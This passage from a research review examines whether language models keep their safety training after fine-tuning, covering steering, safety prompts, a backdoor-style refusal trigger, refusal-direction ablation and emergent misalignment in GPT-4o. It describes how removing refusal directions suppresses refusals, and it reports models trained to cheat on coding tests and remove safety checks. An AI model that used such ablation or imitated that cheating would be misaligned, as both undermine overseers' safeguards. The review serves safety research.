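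It is also unclear whether SPECTRA's main example, the medical Llama, was tuned from the chat version of Llama 2 or the pretrained one. Chhabra and colleagues describe it as a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7b-Chat. Its developers, Rohanian, Nouriborji and Clifton (2024), write in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Instruction Tuning in Biomedical Language Processing* that they started from "the Llama2 7B model" and describe it as a general model, which could mean the pretrained version. But the medical Llama refused all 100 plain harmful requests, which suggests it was tuned from the chat version. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a medical model tuned from the chat version had an ASR of 0.2%, compared with 31.6% for one tuned from the pretrained version.

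In one respect, SPECTRA is better evidence of retention than ordinary steering. It amplifies what is already there, so it can work only if the fine-tuned model still produces some signal along the original direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues' method is informative because it uses only the model's own direction. They report that it restored refusals in Dolphin models, whose developers had deliberately trained them to ignore safety. But pretrained models also distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally, so in both cases the surviving signal could predate safety training.

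The strength of the push needed to produce refusals could help to separate the two explanations, much as the number of examples does in a relearning experiment. Researchers could apply SPECTRA to the financial Gemma and to a pretrained Gemma tuned on the same financial data, and raise $\alpha$ in small steps until each refuses 95% of harmful requests. If the financial Gemma needed a much weaker push, it would have kept something from its safety training. If both needed about the same push, the direction would be imposing refusals on both models.

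## Models that refuse again when given a safety prompt

A safety prompt is a standing instruction to avoid harmful answers. Unlike steering, it doesn't require access to the model's activations. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that adding a safety prompt after fine-tuning on harmless data could undo most of the damage to safety, provided the prompt had not been used during the fine-tuning. After they trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on school mathematics, its attack success rate (ASR) on one set of harmful requests was 11.0%. Adding Meta's safety prompt lowered it to 1.1%.

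In a strategy called "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", developers leave the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and add it when people use the model. The three chat models tested all date from 2023.

### Matching the prompt to the training data

Lyu and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 on the same mathematics problems in different prompt formats. The plain format put only the request between the markers that Llama 2 uses to open and close a user's turn. The Alpaca format added the Alpaca dataset's standard wording, which doesn't mention safety. The safety format added Meta's prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content.

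They then tested every copy in every format. Each cell gives the ASR on 400 harmful requests, followed by accuracy on mathematics problems. The ASR counts only answers that GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score. Results for the fine-tuned models are averages over three random seeds.

| Training format | Tested with plain | Tested with Alpaca | Tested with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.8%, 20.3% | 4.8%, 20.6% | 0.0%, 6.5% |
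| Plain | 11.0%, 33.4% | 20.5%, 24.7% | 1.1%, 30.0% |
| Alpaca | 8.1%, 15.6% | 46.4%, 33.1% | 1.0%, 21.8% |
| Safety | 6.8%, 31.6% | 18.9%, 31.0% | 18.1%, 33.5% |

Developers usually keep the same prompt in training and in use, because a mismatch can make the model worse at its task. But Lyu and colleagues found that in each prompt format they tested, the least safe model was the one trained in that format. The model trained with the safety prompt even became safer when they removed the prompt, and its accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

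A likely reason is that fine-tuning makes the target answers more probable after the training prompt, and the data contain no examples of what should follow a different one. The model's new tendency to answer may therefore depend partly on the prompt format. After six passes through data in which only worked solutions follow the safety prompt, that prompt may no longer trigger refusals. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the mechanism well.

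Training with Meta's safety prompt evidently weakened a different safety prompt as well. This second prompt reminds the model about safety both before and after the request. With it, the attack success rate was 6.9% for the model trained with Meta's prompt, compared with 0.2% for the model trained in the plain format.

Adding the safety prompt only at test time lowered the fine-tuned model's mathematics accuracy by about three points. The same prompt lowered the original model's accuracy much more, from 20.3% to 6.5%. Meta later dropped this prompt as Llama 2's default to make the model more helpful.

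### Other models and other data

Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, and with OpenOrca, a large set of general instructions and answers. The table gives the ASR on the same 400 requests. All fine-tuning used the plain format.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original, plain | Original, safety prompt | Fine-tuned, plain | Fine-tuned, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
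| Llama 2, mathematics | 2.8% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2, OpenOrca | 2.8% | 0.8% | 36.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mathematics | 27.3% | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 50.0% | 4.5% | 77.3% | 19.0% |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from fine-tuning Llama 2 on OpenOrca. This weakened the model's safety far more than fine-tuning on mathematics did, yet the safety prompt reversed nearly all of the loss. The model also kept its gains from OpenOrca on a test of science questions. This result comes from a single training run.

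GPT-3.5 Turbo is a poor example of a prompt restoring lost safety, because in the plain format the model was slightly safer after fine-tuning than before. The prompt also worked less well on the fine-tuned model than on the original. The same was true of Mistral, which still answered 19% of the requests with the safety prompt after fine-tuning, about four times as many as before.

Lyu and colleagues also tested requests whose content resembles the training data. They wrote 100 requests that begin like a school mathematics problem and end with a harmful demand. In one, a man works out how much beer to buy for a party and then wants a social media post that turns the party into a drunk-driving competition. In the plain format, the original Llama 2 answered 4% of these requests and the model trained on mathematics answered 22%. With the safety prompt, the trained model answered 5%.

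Mixing 2,483 safety examples into the mathematics data was less reliable. It lowered the attack success rate from 11.0% to 0.3% on the ordinary harmful requests, but only from 22% to 14% on the disguised ones. The safety examples were mostly short, direct requests, so they resembled the ordinary test much more closely than the disguised one.

### When the safety prompt fails

Leong and colleagues used the same safety prompt on the Llama 2 models they had trained on harmful or identity examples, and it helped only a little. They had trained without system prompts, so adding one at test time created the same mismatch between training and testing that had worked for Lyu and colleagues. The most obvious difference between the two studies is the training data. Lyu and colleagues used mathematics problems, which give a model no practice in answering harmful requests. The harmful examples provide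 that practice, and the identity examples teach the model to obey the user in everything.

The comparison isn't exact, because Leong and colleagues tested the prompt together with supplied refusal openings. They reported unsafe answers relative to the number without an opening, so any benefit the safety prompt brought both with and without an opening may have canceled out. Their result shows that the prompt did little to help the models finish refusals, but it may understate how often the prompt prevented harmful answers.

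Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the safety prompt. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, therefore trained a model with a safety prompt and tested it without one. They used VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B. At each training step, they made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, had Claude Opus score the copies' answers to 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, and moved the model's weights toward those of the copies that scored best. A penalty kept the weights close to their starting values.

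Without the prompt, the share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5%. Accuracy in mathematics fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the penalty on the weights, the unsafe share was 13.8%, too close to 15.4% to be a clear improvement.

Lyu and colleagues found that training with a safety prompt made a model less safe, which seems to contradict this result. But they rewarded only correct mathematics, whereas Latif and colleagues rewarded refusals of harmful requests. Latif and colleagues added the prompt because a model that always answers a harmful request never produces a refusal to reward. All the training methods they compared used the prompt, so the results don't show how much it contributed. Their method also teaches refusal directly, so its success isn't evidence that VibeThinker had kept Qwen's safety training.

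### A hidden prefix

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers controls both the training and the text that reaches the finished model. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense for this situation called BackdoorAlign. The company adds a few safety examples to the customer's data, each starting with a secret prefix of 150 random tokens, and later puts the same prefix in front of every request. The name comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears, but in BackdoorAlign the trigger makes the model refuse harmful requests.

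Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised the attack success rate from 3.3% to 94.9%. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. They then repeated the training with 11 safety examples added, with and without the prefix.

| Safety examples in training | Tested without the prefix | Tested with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
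| 11 without the prefix | 34.9% | 33.1% |
| 11 with the prefix | 26.2% | 3.6% |

The prefix consists of random tokens, so it has almost no effect unless the model has trained with it. After that training, adding it to the prompt lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 26.2% to 3.6% without any change to the weights. A test with only one prompt can therefore miss the model's safer behavior.

A meaningful prefix can also work. When Wang, Li and colleagues used Llama 2's default safety prompt as the prefix, the attack success rate (ASR) was 7.6%. They suggest that random tokens work better because they stand out from ordinary text. The defense was weaker on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the ASR was 14.9%, compared with 60.0% for 11 ordinary safety examples.

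The method lowers task performance somewhat, though measurements of the drop differ. When Wang, Li and colleagues mixed harmful examples with training on database queries, their defense lowered the score on that task from 0.95 to 0.91. Ordinary safety examples lowered it to 0.92, so the prefix accounted for little of the loss. Zhang, He and colleagues found a larger drop when they compared the method with their own one-example repair. For Llama 2, the score on database queries fell from 99.4 to 91.5, and accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 45.8% to 43.2%. GPT-4.1 lost about two points on each. Each group had an interest in a result that favored its own method.

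BackdoorAlign doesn't show that the original safety training survived, because its 11 added examples could have created the refusal behavior instead of linking existing behavior to a new trigger.

### What a returning refusal can prove

A safety prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so unlike retraining, it can't have created the ability to refuse. But refusing again doesn't prove that the original safety training survived, because the prompt also gives the model a rule, which it may be able to follow without any safety training.

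A safety prompt can make a model safer even if the model has not lost any safety behavior. The original Mistral model answered 50% of the harmful requests in the plain format but only 4.5% with the safety prompt. Meta used the same effect to train Llama 2. Its developers had the model write safe answers with a safety prompt, then trained it to give those answers without one. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a safety prompt made three reasoning models safer, though its effect on how often they refused legitimate requests varied.

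Even pretrained models respond to such prompts. A comment under the LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* describes a test of Pythia 12B, a pretrained model. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the user and the assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", although the description never mentions refusing. In many of these refusals, the model claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't do the task, and the comment gives no results for harmless requests, so the model may have refused many of those too.

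*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* reports that pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 handled both harmless and unsafe requests well when the prompt included sample responses but not the requests they answered.

Safety prompts may amplify a signal that pretraining created. Leong and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety prompts moved the activations for harmful requests along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues compared four pretrained models with their chat versions and found that harmful requests activated this direction before any safety training. So when a safety prompt restores refusals in a fine-tuned model, the refusals may not come from the developer's safety training at all.

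When a fine-tuned model refuses again under a new prompt, this is stronger evidence that it kept its safety behavior if the prompt contains no instruction about safety. Lyu and colleagues ran such a test, although they didn't present it as one. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral on mathematics using the Alpaca wording without the chat markers, then tested them on the same wording with and without the markers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the 400 harmful requests.

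| Model | Without chat markers | With chat markers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 16.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 57.5% | 11.0% |
| Mistral, original | 49.8% | 43.0% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 86.5% | 73.0% |

Fine-tuning raised Llama 2's ASR by 41 points without the markers but by only 6 points with them. The model still used what it had learned from fine-tuning, since its accuracy in mathematics was 34.0% without the markers and 32.2% with them. Llama 2 had learned to behave as a chat assistant in the format that uses these markers, and the markers contain no instruction to refuse, so the refusals that returned probably came from its original chat and safety training. This result is the best evidence of suppression in these prompt experiments. Lyu and colleagues had no version of Llama 2 without safety training for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from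 safety training alone.

In Mistral, the markers made much less difference, and fine-tuning raised the ASR by about 30 points even with them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller models became less safe in both chat and non-chat formats, though by different amounts. When safety drops in every format, changing the prompt can't show whether training removed the safety behavior or suppressed it in all of them.

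## Models whose refusals do not follow their refusal direction

Activations might show whether a model has kept its safety behavior when prompts can't, but changes in a model's refusal direction don't always match changes in how often it refuses. Chhabra and colleagues repaired models by strengthening the original refusal direction, which suggests that the safety training remains if the direction does. However, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) describes a Mistral model that kept its direction almost unchanged and still answered 47% of harmful requests. After different training, the same model answered only 1%, even though its direction had turned much further.

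### Four ways to learn the same tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used LoRA to train the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Training on these tasks alone made both models less safe in all six task orders. The average attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

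A common defense is replay, which mixes safety examples into the new data. Their replay set contained 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. A model can learn from this set by reproducing the supplied answers. It can also learn to match the scores that the original model gives to each possible next word in those answers. The training loss has a switch for each:

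$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(z_\theta,\,z_{0}\big)$$

Here $z_\theta$ and $z_0$ are the word scores of the model being trained and the original model, and MSE is the average squared difference between them. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 gives four training conditions: tasks only, supplied answers, matched outputs, and both supplied answers and matched outputs.

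After training, they extracted each model's refusal direction at a fixed layer and compared it with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction hasn't turned and 0 if it has turned by a right angle. In an ablation test, they also projected each model's current direction out of its activations and measured what share of its refusals to 60 harmful requests disappeared. The table gives averages over three task orders. The harmless requests come from OR-Bench-hard, a set of requests written to look harmful.

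| Model and training | ASR | Harmless requests refused | Similarity to original direction | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 1 | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 0.737 | −29% |
| Mistral, supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 0.718 | 19% |
| Mistral, matched outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 0.976 | 32% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 0.960 | 30% |
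| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 1 | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 0.891 | 65% |
| Llama, supplied answers | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.827 | 6% |
| Llama, matched outputs | 4.9% | 74.9% | 0.995 | 71% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 0.992 | 54% |

Training Mistral on supplied answers cut its attack success rate to 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but raised its refusals of harmless requests by 53.4 points. Training it to match the original model's outputs changed the two rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. The original Mistral answered half of the harmful requests, so a model that imitates it will answer about as many.

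The original Llama already refused most of these harmless requests, which left little room for an increase. On the easier XSTest, supplied answers raised Llama's false refusals from 4.8% to 24.9%, while matched outputs left them at 4.5%. A developer who looked only at task scores would miss this increase, because the scores hardly differed between conditions. A replay set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests reduced Mistral's false refusals on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points but raised its ASR by 1 to 6 points.

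The runs without replay also come close to showing a spontaneous return of refusals, which earlier experiments didn't show. In all four orders in which Mistral learned code after another task, its ASR fell during the code training, once from 72.9% to 57.9%. But it never got back to 52.1%, and Llama's ASR fell in only two of the four orders. A model just trained on code completion may also answer a harmful request with harmless code, which would lower ASR without a refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured false refusals only at the end of each sequence.

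### Similar directions, different safety

Two pairs of Mistral models show that the refusal direction is a poor guide to safety. The model with matched outputs and the one with both kinds of replay had almost the same similarity to the original direction (0.976 and 0.960), but their ASRs were 46.7% and 7.1%. With tasks only and with supplied answers, the direction turned by roughly 43 degrees in both models, but the ASRs were 69.6% and 1.0%.

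A retained refusal direction therefore does not show that a model is safe. Mistral's direction did reflect how little its safety had changed, since the original model was also unsafe, with a slightly higher ASR. Llama is a better example of lost safety. After training on tasks only, its direction had turned less than that of the much safer model trained on supplied answers. Removing the direction still eliminated 65% of its remaining refusals, compared with 69% of the original model's. Those refusals seem to work much as they did before, but far fewer harmful requests trigger them, which looks like partial suppression.

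A changed direction is also not a reliable sign that a model is unsafe. *RefusalGuard* attributes lost safety to drift in refusal directions, based on models trained on harmful examples. But in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, a similar drift accompanied the largest gain in safety.

The Llama model trained on supplied answers refused all 60 test requests, and removing its refusal direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals. The result was almost the same with three random seeds. The model behaves safely, but it may be refusing through a mechanism it learned from the replay examples, so its refusals are poor evidence that the original safety training survived.

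The negative figure for Mistral matters less than it seems to. The model initially refused only about nine of the 60 requests, so the change amounts to two or three requests.

### Refusals that survive the removal of one direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested one direction at one layer, and they point out that a different direction or layer could account for the refusals that survived in Llama.

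The wording of the replay examples may have contributed. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) trained a small OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions and varied how many different words the refusals began with. Each refusal pushes the activations toward its own first word, so if all of them start with "I'm sorry", the pushes line up. A quantity called stable rank measures how many directions share the total strength. For the first words in the training data, it is

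$$\mathrm{sr}=\frac{1}{\max_k f_k},$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with word $k$. It is 1 if every refusal begins the same way and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. With more varied openings, the trained model's refusal activations spread over more directions, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer refusals.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took their replay refusals from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Labunets found that answers in this dataset begin in many more ways than OLMo's own refusals do. These varied openings could explain the 6%, but nobody has tested this on Llama.

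The prompts used to extract a direction also affect how many refusals its removal stops. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions from 11 kinds of request that models decline, including hate speech, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6 to one another. Adding almost any of them made a model refuse nearly everything. In Gemma-2-9B, however, removing a direction taken from a single category stopped at most 14.1% of the refusals of harmful requests, while removing one taken from a mixture of all 11 stopped 81.1%. When ablation has little effect, the set of prompts used to extract the direction may have been too narrow.

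In some newer models, removing one direction does little to reduce refusals, whichever method researchers use to find it. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removed up to five directions from Qwen3 models, which reason at length before they answer. The table gives the ASR on plain harmful requests. The single direction is computed in the usual way, as the difference between average activations, and the five come from Winninger's own method.

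| Model | Nothing removed | One direction removed | Five directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 19% |

Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusals in the two largest models, so the increase isn't just damage from the edit. Model size can't be the whole explanation, however. In Qwen2.5-7B, an older model that doesn't reason first, removing one direction raised the ASR from 1% to 65%, and Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals by removing a single direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. What the extra directions represent is also unclear. Adding the third or fourth to Qwen3-8B's activations didn't make it refuse, so they may carry something that refusal depends on but that can't cause it.

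The training method also shapes refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach three pretrained models to refuse: imitating answers, imitating answers that begin with written reasoning, and learning from pairs of better and worse answers. Each method produced a different refusal direction, and in all three models the reasoning method's direction differed most from the other two. In Llama, the component with the strongest effect on refusal was an attention head after plain imitation and an MLP block after the reasoning method. The paired training used fewer prompts, so some of its difference may come from the data.

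A repaired model may therefore refuse reliably along a new direction if the repair used a different method from the original safety training. Its behavior would then look restored even though the old direction would look lost.

### Whether safety has its own part of the weights

Many defenses assume that safety occupies its own subspace, a limited set of directions in the weights that fine-tuning could avoid. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its chat version and extracted the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the chat models on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture of the two, and compared the new weight changes with those directions.

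The directions had strong effects but were not specific to safety. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of an update that lay along them, it improved the model's mathematics more than an equally large part along random directions did. When the update came from harmful data, it also made the model more harmful than the random part did.

Filtering harm out of the fine-tuning update didn't work well either. Training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful data raised its accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. One filtered version of the update lowered harmfulness to 1.69 but also lowered accuracy to 65%. A filter built from a random matrix lowered harmfulness further, to 1.57, with nearly the same accuracy (64%).

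This is good evidence that the largest weight changes from chat training aren't specific to safety. It is weaker evidence that no safety subspace exists, because chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, which may account for most of the difference in weights.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces. This is compatible with the probes that separate the two almost perfectly, because two groups of points can spread out in the same directions and still lie on opposite sides of a line. The overlap measure gives most weight to the directions with the most variation, and the refusal signal may not lie along them.

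Defenses based on subspaces can still work. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) protects components it identifies as sensitive to safety, and reports average harmfulness of 2.4% after fine-tuning Llama 2 on three tasks, about the original level. Such a defense can work even if the directions it protects also serve other purposes, as long as the model can learn the task without disturbing them. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) protects individual coefficients instead of a whole subspace.

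Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested an older defense, SafeLoRA, which projects updates using the same difference between pretrained and chat weights that Ponkshe and colleagues studied. In Llama, it lowered the ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised false refusals from 11.1% to 43.7%. Both figures moved a little over halfway back to the original model's, as we would expect if the projection undid about half of the fine-tuning's effect on refusals in general. At the same setting, it didn't help Mistral.

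### What would count as evidence of retention

An internal measurement has to detect something that safety training added. Finding a refusal direction isn't enough, since Arditi and colleagues found one in pretrained models too. Measuring what the direction does is more promising. When Labunets extracted a direction from the pretrained OLMo, removing it had almost no effect because that model hardly refused anything. In the chat versions, removing the direction eliminated refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) likewise found that a pretrained model's refusal direction works poorly in the chat model trained from it.

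The test also has to use the *original* direction to intervene on the fine-tuned model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) steered models with a refusal vector from an earlier stage of training, and the vector still worked after all but one of the training methods. The paper notes that a failure would be ambiguous, because training could have removed the direction or only rotated it. Success is also ambiguous, because steering can make even models that never had safety training refuse.

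Removing the original direction avoids that problem, but a badly eroded model has few refusals left to remove. Researchers could restore its refusals with a small repair, such as a single safety example, then project out the original direction. The repair probably reactivated the old mechanism if the refusals then disappeared, and probably built a new one if they survived, as they did in the Llama model trained on supplied answers. Applying the same repair to a pretrained model would show whether the old mechanism came from safety training. Removing random directions would show whether the edit simply damages the model.

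A measurement also has to be calibrated for each model. Cao and colleagues found that, among fine-tunes of the same model, the separation between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer closely tracked the loss of refusals. The same amount of separation didn't correspond to the same loss of refusals in other models. Versions of Qwen3-32B whose refusals had weakened kept 57 to 76% of the original separation, while five Gemma versions whose refusals had largely held kept only 42 to 50%.

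## GPT-4o made broadly misaligned and then realigned

Refusal is only one kind of safety behavior. Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions, and OpenAI has found internal features that weaken when this happens. Strengthening these features again largely restores good behavior.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work.

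Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after a model is fine-tuned on bad data from a narrow domain. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. Wang and colleagues also produced it by training on incorrect advice in eight other fields, including health, law and mathematics. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause it.

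The misalignment test used 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Misalignment in this sense is different from no longer refusing harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a Qwen model in this way, and its results on a standard test with harmful requests did not change strongly.

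### Realignment with secure code or health advice

Realignment is further fine-tuning that returns a misaligned model to good behavior on standard tests. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, the share of misaligned answers was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. The 0.1% came from a single ambiguous answer.

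The paper gives inconsistent counts of the examples used for realignment. Thirty-five steps of four examples each make 140, but the text gives 120 and a summary table gives 200. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives 30 steps, or 120 examples. By any of these counts, realignment used no more than about 3% as many examples as the fine-tuning that misaligned the model.

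The health advice worked on the 44 questions, but at the end of realignment, the model trained on it was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that secure code more fully reverses the original fine-tuning, while health advice mainly stops the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects. On a wider set of 179 prompts, every kind of misbehavior declined during realignment, but some had not fully returned to normal levels after 180 steps.

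Health advice has nothing to do with programming, but each example shows an assistant giving careful and honest help, so training on these examples could teach good behavior as well as reactivate it. Like the quick repairs of refusals, this experiment also had no comparison with a model that had never learned the good behavior.

### A feature for toxic characters

To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features:

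$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and $a_i$ is how active it is at the current token. The constant $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every token. This SAE had 2.1 million features, but only 64 could be active for any one token. That limit tends to give each feature a meaning that people can work out by reading the texts that activate it most.

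The researchers trained the SAE on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o. They compared how active each feature was on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.

The feature with the strongest effect is called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

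A further test suggests why training on bad car advice would strengthen the toxic persona feature. Wang and colleagues steered the original model toward this persona, without fine-tuning it, and measured how well it predicted the answers in each dataset. Steering improved its predictions on all the incorrect advice and worsened them on almost all the correct advice. Training on bad advice therefore favors this feature, which also affects answers on other subjects.

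Realignment lowered the activity of the toxic persona feature. But in the model realigned with health advice, the feature stayed above its starting level, even though only 0.5% of the model's answers were still misaligned.

Other results in the paper suggest this remainder may matter. When only 5% of a training set was bad, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active while the misalignment score stayed at zero. GPT-4o models trained to cheat on coding tests also scored zero, although the feature was more active in them than in models that hadn't learned to cheat. The cheating models more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and more often removed safety checks. Higher activity in this feature can therefore accompany misbehavior that the 44 questions don't detect. In later experiments, some realigned models still misbehaved when prompts resembled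 the bad data.

However, the SAE learned its features from the pretrained model, so it can represent changes only in terms of features that model already had. If fine-tuning also created new features, this method could easily miss them.

### Features of a helpful assistant

Some features become less active in misaligned models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reports a search, using the same SAE, through the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. Many of the features that could realign a model were related to answering questions or giving advice.

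The feature whose activation fell most was also the most effective at reducing misalignment. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona", and it is very active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, and fewer than 1% of their answers were incoherent.

The fine-tuned models produced less of an internal signal associated with good behavior, but their later layers still responded when researchers restored it, which makes this the closest parallel to suppressed safety behavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes caused by the subject alone.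 Features related to refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity were weaker in the misaligned models, and strengthening such features could substantially reduce misalignment. But most of the features that changed had no apparent connection to alignment, and the researchers chose candidate features by reading descriptions of them.

As with the refusal direction, successful steering doesn't prove that earlier alignment training survived. The assistant feature comes from pretraining, where it responds to instructional and explanatory web pages. Chat training probably associated it with the assistant's turn. *The Assistant Axis* describes a related direction in several models, and steering toward it reinforces helpful and harmless behavior.

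In the original GPT-4o, strengthening the toxic persona feature caused misalignment, but weakening the assistant features that worked best for realignment often had little effect. OpenAI therefore calls the toxic features "active drivers" of misalignment and the assistant features "protective".

### Harmful persona or lost alignment

On OpenAI's account, bad data strengthens a harmful character that the model learned in pretraining but that the assistant had not shown before. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this view with persona directions extracted before any bad fine-tuning.

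*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues instead that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment, returning it toward its pretrained behavior. The paper supports this by comparing the pretrained, original aligned and misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The pretrained and misaligned models assigned similar probabilities to an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous people, while the original model assigned it a much lower probability.

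Giordani also compared the models' activations while they processed insecure code. The difference between the original and pretrained models' averages gives an "alignment direction" for each layer $l$:

$$\mathbf{v}_l=\boldsymbol{\mu}_l^{\text{original}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_l^{\text{pretrained}}$$

Along this direction, the misaligned model stayed close to the original in the early layers and moved back toward the pretrained model in the deeper ones.

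This measurement can make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose the pretrained model's average is at $(0, 0)$, the original's at $(10, 0)$ and the misaligned model's at $(4, 20)$. Along the line between the first two, the misaligned model has moved 60% of the way from the original back to the pretrained model. But it is about 20 units from each of them, while they are only 10 units from each other. The comparison also used insecure code, the same data that had misaligned the model, so it is weaker evidence about answers to ordinary questions.

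A third experiment paired identical insecure code with either a request for ordinary code or a request for insecure code for teaching or research. Training on the second version doesn't cause emergent misalignment. Giordani found that the two versions often pushed the weights in unrelated or opposite directions, but only after subtracting the mean from the gradients, which can itself make similar gradients opposite. For example, $(5, 1)$ and $(5, 3)$ point in similar directions, but subtracting their mean, $(5, 2)$, leaves $(0, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are opposite. Giordani acknowledges that the gradient analysis alone isn't definitive causal proof of erosion.

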